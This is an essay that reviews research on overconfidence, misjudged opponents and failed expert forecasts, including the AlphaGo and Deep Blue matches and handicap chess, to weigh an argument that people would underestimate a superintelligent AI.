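### Telling people that the opponent is good

If people can't conceive of anyone who thinks further than they do, telling them that their opponent is an expert should make no difference. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* with undergraduates who played in groups of eight for a $10 prize. One set of 91 played against each other. Another 99 each replaced one member of a group of economics graduate students, and read in the instructions that the other seven had training in games of this kind.

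The average choice was 35.1 against fellow undergraduates and 28.6 against the graduates. None of the students who played their peers chose a number below 1, but 10% of those who faced the graduates did.

The experimenters also had 85 students each play against seven computers, which the students knew would pick numbers at random. The best choice is then easy to calculate. If the other seven players average *m*, a player who counts their own number in the average should choose 14*m*/22, or 31.8 when *m* is 50. About half of the students chose a number near this. The other half either did not take even one step of reasoning or did not take the game seriously.

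The undergraduates' median choice against the graduates was 27, which by the same formula is the best reply to opponents who average about 42. This suggests they had a low opinion of people with training in the game, although students who wrote numbers at random pulled the median up. Most of the change came from the small group who moved nearly to 0. The share of students at level 2 rose only from 18% to 20%.

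In a further experiment, 54 students each wrote down eight numbers, one for every possible mix of graduates and computers that chose at random. A little more than half seemed to answer at random. The rest lowered their numbers as graduates replaced computers. These students did not always reason as far as they could, and reasoned further when they thought their opponents were better.

This is evidence against the bluntest form of premise 3. Many people who reason about opponents at all can accept that an opponent reasons further than they do, and they change their play when someone tells them so.

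It is less clear how far the result extends, because the guessing game makes it easy to adjust for a stronger opponent. To predict what a level-2 student would do, Agranov and colleagues had to add the assumption that the student takes the graduates to be exactly one level higher. A student who would choose 22 among peers then expects about 14 from the graduates and answers with a number just under 10. One extra level is easy to imagine because it takes only one more multiplication by two thirds. Even an opponent with no limits is easy to predict, since anyone can work out that the sequence ends at 0. The guessing game is like noughts and crosses in this respect, but chess is different, because an amateur can know that a grandmaster sees further without knowing which moves the grandmaster has found.

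Practice at looking ahead in one game may not carry over to another. Agranov and colleagues mention an experiment by Buhren and Frank (2010) in which chess players' guesses were very similar to the general population's.

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models how far people think separately from what they believe about their opponent's limits, a distinction that level-k reasoning does not make. People act as if they weigh the mental effort of another step of reasoning against what they stand to gain from it, so how far they think depends on both their ability and the stakes. Which of these limits their thinking matters for the argument from intelligence gaps, because the remedies differ. If people think too little about a strong opponent because little seems to be at stake, a credible warning should make them think harder. If they have reached the limit of their ability,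 a warning can make them more cautious but can't help them reason further.

### Guessing against language models

The computers in the New York experiment picked numbers at random. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used chatbots instead. In April 2024, 72 students played the two-thirds game in groups of three for £3 a round, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as advanced language models.

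Students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots. Half of them chose lower numbers against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while those who chose higher numbers did so by only about 7 points. The number who chose 0 rose from 3 students (4.2%) to 11 (15.3%). Six of those 11 explained that a language model could reason its way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although cooperating doesn't increase the total prize in this game.

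Some of the difference may come from practice. Every student had played several versions of the game against people before playing against the chatbots, and may have had longer to think. In three of the four sessions, students played the matching game against people late enough to have done most of that thinking already. In those sessions alone, the gap between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points, which could easily be chance. The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is more robust, but with so few students it also falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

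The students who chose 0 overrated their opponents. Both chatbots picked 50, the number a player gives without thinking about the other players. ChatGPT explained its choice by citing "the centipede game", which is a different game. Overrating the chatbots did not hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. The chatbots were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and their choices don't show how the systems of 2026 would play.

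The argument from intelligence gaps depends on people overlooking more of a strong opponent's options than they invent. But in this game, a noticeable minority credited a machine with more skill than it had, based on its reputation. They may also have drawn on the common idea that computers are perfectly logical. That idea would help them in a logic puzzle, but it wouldn't help them foresee a kind of plan nobody has thought of.

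### Whether people see the levels above their own

A person can respect an expert and still misjudge how far ahead the expert is. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, the story about the small-town chess player Mr. Humman, offers a hypothesis about why. Humman believes that chess has a limited stock of core insights, that he and a few others in town have learned them all, and that everyone who has learned them belongs to a "top tier" in which nobody is simply better than anybody else. He accepts that the visiting master may have played three times as many games, but he reasons that the important lessons come first, so the extra practice might make the master 10% better at a given tactic.

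Humman's hypothesis is that people can see differences in skill below their own level but not above it. This goes beyond ordinary conceit, since somebody who overrates themselves a little may still know that there are several levels of player above them. One way to test the hypothesis would be to show club players a set of games without names or ratings and ask them to rank the players. If it is right, they would correctly rank the players weaker than themselves and lump all the stronger ones together.

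Studies of self-rating test the simpler idea that people overestimate their own ability. The best-known explanation is the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning's 1999 proposal that people who are bad at something lack the knowledge to recognise that they are bad at it. Their weakest performers overrated themselves the most, a pattern now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* describes a later refinement by Sanchez and Dunning, the "beginner's bubble", in which people with no experience of a subject are not overconfident but become so after learning a little. Their skill catches up with their confidence only later.

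Critics soon pointed out that the pattern can arise without any difference in self-knowledge. Suppose 100 people take a test, none of them has any idea how it went, and each guesses that they did better than 60% of the others. The bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, overrate themselves by about 47 points. The top quarter, who average about the 87th, underrate themselves by about 27. On a graph, the worst performers would seem to have the least insight, even though all 100 people know equally little about how they did.

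Luck can also make poor performers look overconfident. Some of the lowest scorers on any one test had a bad day, so they seem to overrate themselves when they describe their usual ability correctly. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, accepts that this kind of statistical effect, together with task difficulty, can account for part of the difference between good and poor performers. To avoid this problem, researchers need a separate measure of skill and participants who already know how they compare with others.

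### Forecasts with money at stake

People can also state odds they wouldn't bet on. In the story, Humman gives himself a 40% chance against the master, and a young woman then offers him a bet at three to one. If he believed his own figure, he would expect to gain 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1, or 60 cents for every dollar he staked. He turns the bet down because he will probably lose. It is hard to know what his 40% meant, and the same doubt applies to any survey that asks people how good they are without penalizing flattering answers.

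In *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) asked players at a one-day chess tournament in Sintra, Portugal, in 2005 to predict, before play began, what percentage of the field they would finish ahead of. A perfect forecast earned €10, an error of two percentage points earned €6, and an error of four or more earned nothing. About two thirds of the 93 players answered. The organisers had posted everyone's Elo rating at the entrance to the hall.

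On average, the chess players expected to finish 6 to 7 percentage points higher than they did, or about six places, and weaker players made larger errors. In two California poker tournaments, the average error was 7 to 10 points, and the players' forecasts were no better than random guesses with some optimism added. The chess players knew roughly where they stood, but they could have made better forecasts, and earned more, by using what they knew about the strength of the other entrants.

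This neglect of the competition is more relevant to the argument than vanity is. Park and Santos-Pinto describe an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo (1999) in which people decided whether to enter a market where only the higher-ranked entrants would do well. More people entered when a test of skill set the ranks than when chance did. Still more entered when they had volunteered knowing that skill would pay. These volunteers seem to have thought they were good at this sort of thing and forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference-group neglect.

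People don't always overrate themselves. In other experiments that Park and Santos-Pinto review, people thought they would beat others on easy tests and lose to them on hard ones. In one set of 12 sessions, participants overestimated their standing in three, underestimated it in two and showed no bias in seven. When a task feels difficult, people apparently forget that it is difficult for their rivals too. The public might therefore overrate itself against a very capable AI if the contest sounded easy, as switching the AI off does, and underrate itself if the contest sounded hard.

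To find the cause of the error, Simons studied competitive players at a bridge club. Over two months, they predicted their results before each session and found out afterwards how accurate they had been. They knew how good they were compared with the other members and remembered their past results without bias. They still predicted better scores than they got, and the weaker players overestimated their scores by more.

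Ignorance can't explain this, because these players had the knowledge that poor performers lack according to Kruger and Dunning's theory. Simons suggests they were just optimistic that they would do better this time. An optimistic bridge player still knows that stronger players exist and roughly how much stronger they are, whereas Humman has no idea. Evidence of optimism therefore only weakly supports the claim that people fail to see what a stronger opponent can do.

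### Chess players who know their rating

*Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether losing cures overconfidence. The researchers surveyed 3,388 rated tournament players aged 5 to 88 from 22 countries, with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, the idea goes back more than 25 years, to a pilot study for which Christopher Chabris, one of the researchers, went to tournaments and recruited 159 players one at a time. The team shelved the project because they needed far more people.

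Few activities give people better information about their own skill than tournament chess. A player's rating changes after every tournament and appears publicly next to their name, and players talk about ratings constantly. They also have little to argue about after a defeat because, as lead author Patrick Heck told APS Observer, both sides have the same possibilities on the board. In a negotiation, by contrast, people can get a worse deal and never find out.

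Players in the survey stated their official rating and then the rating they thought would reflect their true current strength. They also predicted their scores in imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings. Young (2025), reporting on the study for the British Psychological Society, notes that on average the players knew their official ratings but thought they were better than those ratings indicated. Close to 60% considered their rating too low, 29% thought it about right, and 14% thought it too high.

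The average player claimed to be 89 points stronger than their rating, an advantage that gives an expected score of 62.5% under the Elo formula. Similarly, average players expected to win about six out of ten games against someone with the same rating, although the correct forecast is a tie. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the highest-rated players rated themselves about right. Every social and demographic group examined showed signs of overconfidence.

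The players may have been improving faster than their ratings showed. If so, their ratings should soon have risen to the level they claimed, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached it. This is a strict test, because a player who claimed 90 extra points and deserved 60 would count as a failure. Someone who rarely enters tournaments also has little chance to gain 90 points in a year, however good they are. But there would have to be a great many such cases to raise 11.3% to a majority.

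The result also stands up fairly well to the statistical objections to Kruger and Dunning. A player whose rating is low because of recent bad luck is right to call it too low, and such cases may exaggerate the difference between weak and strong players. But luck can't explain an average error of 89 points across the whole sample, because for every unlucky player there should be a lucky one whose rating is too high. Recruitment is a more plausible source of bias. The team found participants through the US Chess Federation, a chess magazine and a chess-training app, and people who pay attention to chess training may be unusually hopeful about their own progress.

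Accounts of the survey do not mention any payment for accuracy, so some of the 89 points could be the kind of claim that Humman would not bet on. It is unlikely that all of them are, because the players who made paid forecasts at Sintra were also too optimistic, even though it cost them money.

### Whether losing teaches people anything

The chess study suggests that overconfidence is hard to remove, since players were still overconfident after an average of nearly two decades of public results. This supports part of the argument from intelligence gaps, but it also casts doubt on the argument's claim that people are complacent because they lack such experience. If chess players remain overconfident after long experience of losing, lack of experience may not be the main cause, and giving people more experience may not help much.

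Tournament losses, however, differ from those the argument describes. Many tournaments use the Swiss system, in which winners play winners and losers play losers after the first round, so most players soon face opponents of about their own strength. They lose often, but usually narrowly and to someone they might beat next time, so they can easily blame a bad day. The study has no equivalent of a hundred losses in a row to the same opponent, which would be harder to explain away.

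Other researchers are more hopeful about feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites studies in which extensive practice with clear, immediate feedback reduced every kind of overconfidence, but adds that such feedback is rare in life. Chess seems to provide it. The two findings may be compatible because chess players get feedback on their games but not on their forecasts, since few write down the score they expect and compare it with their result. Simons's bridge players made this comparison for two months and stayed overconfident, so if this explanation is right, two months was not enough.

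Overconfidence may also last because people enjoy it. UCLA Anderson Review reports separate research in which people with low skill and high confidence were unusually satisfied with their lives, careers and relationships. The researchers were not testing for this, and they want more studies before anyone relies on it.

### How much 89 points matters against a stronger opponent

Under the Elo formula, overestimating one's own rating by 89 points distorts a player's expected score most against an equal opponent and barely changes it against a much stronger one. The table's second column gives the expected score according to the ratings, and the third gives the score a player would expect if they believed themselves 89 points stronger than they are.

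| Opponent's lead in rating | Expected score from the ratings | Score an overconfident player would expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 24% | 35% |
| 400 | 9% | 14% |
| 800 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 2,449 | about 1 in 1.3 million | about 1 in 790,000 |

In every row below the first, the overconfident player still expects to lose. In the last row, which shows the gap between a casual player and the engine Stockfish 14, both forecasts are practically zero. The weakest players in the survey overrated themselves by more than the average, but even an error three times the average would raise the 1% in the fourth row only to about 4%.

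Real tournament players err in the same direction as Humman, but by much less. The story doesn't give his actual rating, but if he were a fair club player at 1500, he would be 830 points short of the 2330 that his forecast requires, which is more than nine times the average error in the survey.

The table assumes that the player knows how strong the opponent is. In chess, anyone can look up a rating, but an amateur facing an unrated stranger has to judge from the stranger's moves, and may well fail to see what is good about them, as Humman did. Outside games there are no such ratings, so people facing an AI would be in the amateur's position. Misjudging the opponent could then matter far more than misjudging oneself. The evidence on how people misjudge opponents is mixed. The players at Sintra made too little use of the ratings on the wall, and the undergraduates in New York adjusted only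 modestly when told that they faced trained graduates. But the students who faced the chatbots made the opposite mistake, taking two mediocre opponents for good ones.

### The size of the gaps in these studies

The skill gaps in these studies are no larger than those found between humans. The graduate students had taken courses that the undergraduates had not. The chatbots of 2024 played the guessing game worse than most of the people they faced. The Sintra tournament and the bridge club were both local. The chess survey covers the widest range of skill, from weak players to a grandmaster then ranked 20th in the world, but its main finding is about how players see themselves rather than how they fare against someone far better.

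The 89 points don't measure how badly people would misjudge a superintelligence. If the error stays at about that size however strong the opponent is, premise 3 is true but barely matters, because people would still know that they were going to lose. If the error grows with the gap, so that everyone far above a person's own level looks about equally good, Humman is a fair caricature and premise 3 is strong enough to support the argument. Asking people about slightly better opponents can't settle which of these is right. Forecasts that experts made before they faced a much stronger machine, such as the Go champion Lee Sedol's before his 2016 match against AlphaGo, are better evidence.

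## What champions and experts expected before stronger machines arrived

Lee Sedol of South Korea is one of the strongest players in the history of Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones on a grid. In March 2016, he played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Journalists asked him about his chances before the match, between games and afterwards, so there is a dated record of what a champion expected from an opponent that beat him.

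### Lee Sedol's forecasts

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. It shocked Go players, who had thought computers were generations away from matching people. In February, CTV News reported that Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He said that, judging by the October games, the program was still a few levels below him and had not had enough time to improve since. He added that in a year or two the result would be really hard to guess.

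On 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee Sedol still expected to win the match but no longer expected to win every game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He had just heard an explanation of AlphaGo's algorithm and thought the program might have acquired some human intuition after all.

He lost the first game and told reporters, "I have never thought I would lose" (The Star, *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, 2024). On 10 March he lost again and said he would try to win at least one game. Within two days, his hopes had fallen from at least four wins to at least one. He lost the third game on 12 March, won the fourth on 13 March and lost the fifth on 15 March.

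Even then, Lee Sedol did not feel that AlphaGo was necessarily better than he was, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He retired three years later, convinced that people could no longer compete with computers at Go. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) admitted that he had expected an easy victory and had underestimated the machine. In April 2026, he said that facing AlphaGo had made him realise how limited his perspective was, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* (2026).

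Five games can't settle which of two players is better unless the gap is large, so Lee's comment after the fifth game wasn't necessarily denial. If he and AlphaGo had been equally strong, he would have won one game or none about 19% of the time. If he had been strong enough to expect a 4–1 win, that chance would have been about 0.7%. The match was therefore stronger evidence against his forecast than for AlphaGo's superiority. Clearer evidence that people had fallen behind came the following winter, when an improved version won 60 online games in a row against professionals.

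### A wrong estimate of speed

Lee's main mistake was to judge a fast-improving opponent by old games. Under the Elo formula, a player who expects to win 4–1 needs a lead of about 240 points. In 2017, DeepMind published ratings of 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee, a gain of 595 points in five months. If Lee was 240 points better than the program he had studied, he was about 355 points worse than the one he met. He could expect to win about 0.6 games out of five, and he won one.

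This calculation is partly circular, because DeepMind used the match result to calibrate its ratings against those of human players. But it shows that Lee could have judged the October games correctly and still been badly wrong about the March match.

Other experts relied on the same games. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer compared AlphaGo with a child prodigy who lacked experience, and expected Lee to win. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the October games caused little alarm because AlphaGo played familiar openings and made visible mistakes. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, however, thought the two sides had an equal chance.

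According to the argument from intelligence gaps, people misjudge what a system of known strength can do. Misjudging how fast a system will improve is a different error. Someone surprised by how much a nephew has grown may still know what tall people can reach. Underestimating how fast a system will improve can still be dangerous, since it leaves people less time to prepare, but it isn't evidence that they would misjudge a superintelligence if they knew they were facing one.

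Some of Lee's confidence did come from a belief about what machines can do. On the eve of the match, he said it seemed hard for AI to catch up with human intuition. That belief is closer to the argument's claim, because it assumes a limit on the opponent's ability that doesn't depend on how recent the evidence is. But he had already begun to doubt it after hearing how the program worked.

### Moves 37 and 78

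In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's on the right side of the board. Most professionals would not have considered it, and it was later seen as the turning point. The commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead, which made DeepMind's team nervous, although AlphaGo's estimate of its chances rose through the second half. Hassabis (2016) notes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running account of the match, that several of AlphaGo's moves surprised the expert commentators.

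Professionals misread AlphaGo partly because it maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, which can look like a mistake to a player who counts points. This also made close scores misleading. After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon thought that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and predicted a far closer fifth game. He was right about the score, since Lee was only about two and a half points behind when he resigned, but AlphaGo had not been trying to win by more.

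The commentators' confusion is better evidence for the argument than Lee's forecast. They were watching AlphaGo's moves as it made them, rather than relying on old games, and still could not tell which were good. However, this is mainly evidence about predicting and judging moves, rather than match results. After losing twice, Lee hoped to win a single game, and he did win one.

In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 was a wedge in the centre of the board, which AlphaGo had given an extremely low probability. AlphaGo answered badly. Its estimated chance of winning was still 70% on the next move, but fell sharply eight moves later, and it eventually resigned. AlphaGo probably missed the move because it discarded unpromising lines of play to save time, including this one. Gu Li, another of the world's best players, had not foreseen the move either. A weaker agent may be unable to list a stronger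 one's options, but the stronger agent can also miss some of the weaker one's. People later confirmed this by finding repeatable ways to beat Go programs.

### Kasparov's "few years"

In the best-known chess precedent, Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, in 1989, but lost the first game of his match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. In that game, the machine gave up a pawn with no obvious way of winning it back. Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and wrote that he had thought a computer would never make it. Deep Blue had found the move by calculation, which Time's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* attributes to the machine's speed.

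Kasparov adapted and won the match 4–2. He noticed that Deep Blue drifted without a plan when it had no concrete goal to calculate towards, so he avoided giving it one. Deep Blue could not work out his priorities. Kasparov called its intelligence inefficient and inflexible, and concluded that he had "a few years left".

Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the May 1997 rematch in New York, according to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. He had dominated the end of the previous match, and his rating had since risen to a record 2820. But IBM's team had spent the year preparing in secret. They doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions per second and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on its chess knowledge. Commentators noticed the extra speed but undervalued the better chips and added chess knowledge, according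 to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. Like Lee, they judged the new machine by the previous version's games. Kasparov lost 2½ to 3½.

In the second game, Deep Blue could have won material but played a quiet bishop move instead, which kept its advantage and left Kasparov without counterplay. Kasparov said that only the world's top players could have found this move, and he could not reconcile it with the machine's later failure to detect what he called an easy draw. He suggested that people might have been making moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation. Deep Blue searched for roughly 15 minutes before playing the bishop move, instead of its usual three, because it had found problems with capturing the material. The draw lay a few moves deeper than it could search.

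Kasparov misjudged what a system could do, because he ruled out an explanation that turned out to be true. He kept saying that he knew how computers played, but his knowledge came from the computers he had already met, as premise 3 would predict. Unlike Mr. Humman, the small-town player in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, he saw at once how good the move was, but he couldn't believe that a machine had found it.

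The match result makes Deep Blue look further ahead than it was. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and he lost the sixth after a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move. A draw in either game would have tied the match. Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of forecasts about computer chess and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion*, the next two matches between a computer and a world champion were tied, and no computer beat a reigning champion in a match again until 2006. Kasparov was wrong about how soon he would lose to a machine, but if "a few years left" meant the time before machines were clearly better, that time was longer than he expected.

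### Forecasts that overrated the machine

People have also expected too much of machines. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 39 years after the forecast.

David Levy, the Scottish chess master who wrote the 1997 review of forecasts, had bet against a similar prediction. After losing to him at chess at a party in 1968, the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Other AI experts joined McCarthy's side of the bet, and the total reached £1,250. Levy won the bet in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½.

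Levy, too, had underestimated the machines. He wrote after the match that his opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" when he made the bet. In 1973 he had been tempted to guess that no program would earn the title of International Master, roughly two ranks below world champion, before the end of the century. He wrote then that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The program Deep Thought beat him in 1989. In 1996 he said he would stake his life on Kasparov's ability to win all six games against Deep Blue, but Kasparov lost the first. By the end of that month, Maclean's (1996) had quoted Levy comparing the machine's style to that of the former champion Bobby Fischer.

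In *Scientific American*'s "The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move", an interviewer asked Deep Blue's builders why their computer had not reached a rating of 3,200 by 1992, as an earlier article seemed to promise. C.J. Tan, the team's manager, said the project had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, said they had never predicted 3,200 and that readers had misinterpreted a graph showing what would happen if current trends continued.

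| Year | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Too high |
| 1968 | McCarthy: a program able to beat Levy within ten years | Levy won in 1978 and lost in 1989 | Too high |
| 1973 | Levy: probably no program of International Master rank before 2000 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 | Too low |
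| 1996 | Levy: Kasparov could win 6–0 | Kasparov won 4–2 | Too low |
| 1997 | Most experts: at least four points out of six for Kasparov | Kasparov scored 2½ | Too low |
| 2016 | Lee: 5–0 or 4–1 to himself | AlphaGo won 4–1 | Too low |

### Why famous upsets are a biased sample

More of the forecasts in the table were too low than too high, but the table can't show that people usually underestimate machines. It lists famous cases, and most are famous because the forecast failed. Few people cite the matches that the human favourite won, such as Kasparov's against Deep Thought.

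Any steadily improving program will eventually produce an upset, however good the forecasters are. Suppose a champion plays such a program every year and always predicts victory, winning nine times and losing the tenth. Only the tenth forecast makes the news, although nine correct forecasts out of ten is a good record. Showing that people systematically underestimate machines would require evidence that the upset came earlier than forecasters had expected on average.

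The timing of matches adds another bias, because a company can wait to stage one until private tests suggest that its program has a good chance, while the public has only older games to go on. Forecasts made before such a match are therefore more likely to be too low than forecasts about AI in general. Forecasts that are too high usually fail without an event to mark it, as when Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast ran out in 1968. That forecast is well known mainly because sceptics like to quote it, and their collections of failed promises overrepresent forecasts that were too high.

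A fairer method is to collect forecasts before anyone knows how they will turn out, whether or not they concern a famous contest. Levy's 1997 review partly followed this method, comparing two decades of predictions with trends in how many positions programs examined per second and how much their playing strength rose each year.

### What mathematicians and forecasters expected in 2026

People recorded a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, before a proof was released. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with its AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, which a computer can check step by step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate checks had finished without errors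 by the next day.

Just before the announcement that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, forecasts on Metaculus put a proof at about 2035, and as recently as July they had put it in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many Metaculus users do not update their forecasts often, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than this, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better, giving a probability of 0.05% when asked about a proof within 40 days.

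Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who argues that this result is harder to dismiss as selective than earlier ones. AI might have solved famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades beforehand. This is a good answer to the charge that someone picked the problem afterwards, but it doesn't account for how often people were wrong about the other things they expected AI to do by 2026.

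Some forecasters then raised their expectations sharply. Within about a week, traders on a prediction market went from a 5% chance to more than 50% that another famous question, P versus NP, would be answered by 2028. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the old figure had been too low but the jump was an overreaction.

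Expectations had been changing before the proof. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey suggests that AI's progress had surprised people who know the field well, but this is indirect evidence because a career also depends on how universities respond to AI.

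Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Like the Metaculus forecast, this was a correction about how soon AI will reach a given level, so it is little evidence of whether people understand what an AI at that level could do.

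Alpöge's experience is more relevant to that question, because he had worked closely with Claude for months and knew its abilities well. Alpöge (2026) writes that he steered the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, and that afterwards "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of constructions should be, could make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics it uses.

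Yet he was surprised mostly by the route to the solution. Once he had an important earlier piece of the argument, in October, he thought he could solve the problem with enough sleepless nights. He foresaw the result but not the steps, much as an amateur can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves. However, he was working with the machine rather than against it. Grandmasters' surprise at how well engines play with missing pieces is closer to the claim about intelligence gaps, because they already knew how strong the engines were.

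## How much extra material makes up for weaker play: handicap chess

When two chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can start without a piece. This is called giving odds, so at queen odds the stronger player starts without a queen. The handicap at which both sides score equally measures how much material makes up for a given gap in skill. Players count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full set of pieces, leaving out the king, adds up to 39.

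### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a playing strength of about 1100, tried several handicaps against Stockfish 14 at the highest level available on Lichess. In an even game, the Elo formula gives a player of that strength about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning. The last column of the table shows the rating a player would need to get the same results without a handicap.

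| Stockfish starts without | Material | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rook | 39 to 34 | about 2% | about 2870 |
| two bishops | 39 to 33 | about 50% | 3549 |
| a queen | 39 to 30 | about 90% | about 3930 |

titotal avoided gross blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the amateur begins with 30% more material than Stockfish. Once both sides have traded all their knights and bishops, the amateur leads by 27 points to 18, or 50%. Each trade also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

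Rook odds were much harder, although a rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and played about 30 more before winning one. The extra rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so the opening is effectively even. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

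titotal concluded that an amateur can beat a far superior player, given an extra queen, and that some shortage of resources will always be too great for any intelligence to overcome. This was a reply to Robert Miles's argument that nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent, however the details go. One commenter answered with an example in which people are the skilled side. In many strategy games, the computer gets large extra resources at the higher difficulty levels, and good human players still beat it reliably.

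The experiment was small, and the 50% result at two-bishop odds comes from only four games, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The queen-odds result is clearer, because someone with almost no chance in an even game couldn't win nine games out of ten by luck.

### What a knight is worth

An extra piece helps a good player more than a bad one. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has played many games against students in which he started without a knight. Kaufman, then rated about 2400, broke even against students rated about 1800, so the extra knight was worth about 600 rating points to them. An 1800 could give a knight to a 1400, and a 1400 could give one to an 1100. Kaufman put the knight's value at around 1,000 points for an International Master but only about 50 for an average eight-year-old. The weaker the players, the sooner they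 are likely to blunder a piece back. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a skilled player, when he played without a queen.

These figures don't fit titotal's results. On Kaufman's scale, a knight is worth about 300 points to an 1100 player, so a queen, which counts for three knights, might be worth about 900. With an extra queen, titotal should then be an even match for an opponent rated about 2000. But titotal scored 90% against an engine rated 3549, as if the queen were worth more than 2,800 points.

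Kaufman's estimates come from games in which a human gave odds to an opponent they knew was weaker. Stockfish earned its rating in even games, so the rating doesn't show how well it plays a hopeless position against an amateur. titotal suggested that a grandmaster might do better than the engine at rook odds by choosing traps that an amateur would fall into.

### Why a perfect opponent is the wrong assumption

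An ordinary chess engine looks for the move that leads to the best result if the opponent replies as well as possible. This works very well in an even game between strong players. But an engine that starts a queen down will lose to perfect replies whatever it plays, so this method does little to favour positions that the opponent would find difficult.

An example with invented numbers shows what a program gives up by assuming its opponent will play perfectly. A losing program can play a quiet move, which leaves it a 10% chance of winning, or set a trap, which leaves it a 40% chance if the opponent falls for it and 2% if not. Against a perfect opponent, the quiet move is better, since the trap would leave only the 2% chance. Against a person who falls for half of such traps, the trap is better, with a 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21% chance of winning.

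The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, set out to build a program that takes the second view. They first tried a setting called contempt, which makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that this worked less well the more pieces they removed. Missing bishops caused particular trouble. The network, which is the part of the program that judges positions, seemed to evaluate the board as if the bishops were still there, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence left.

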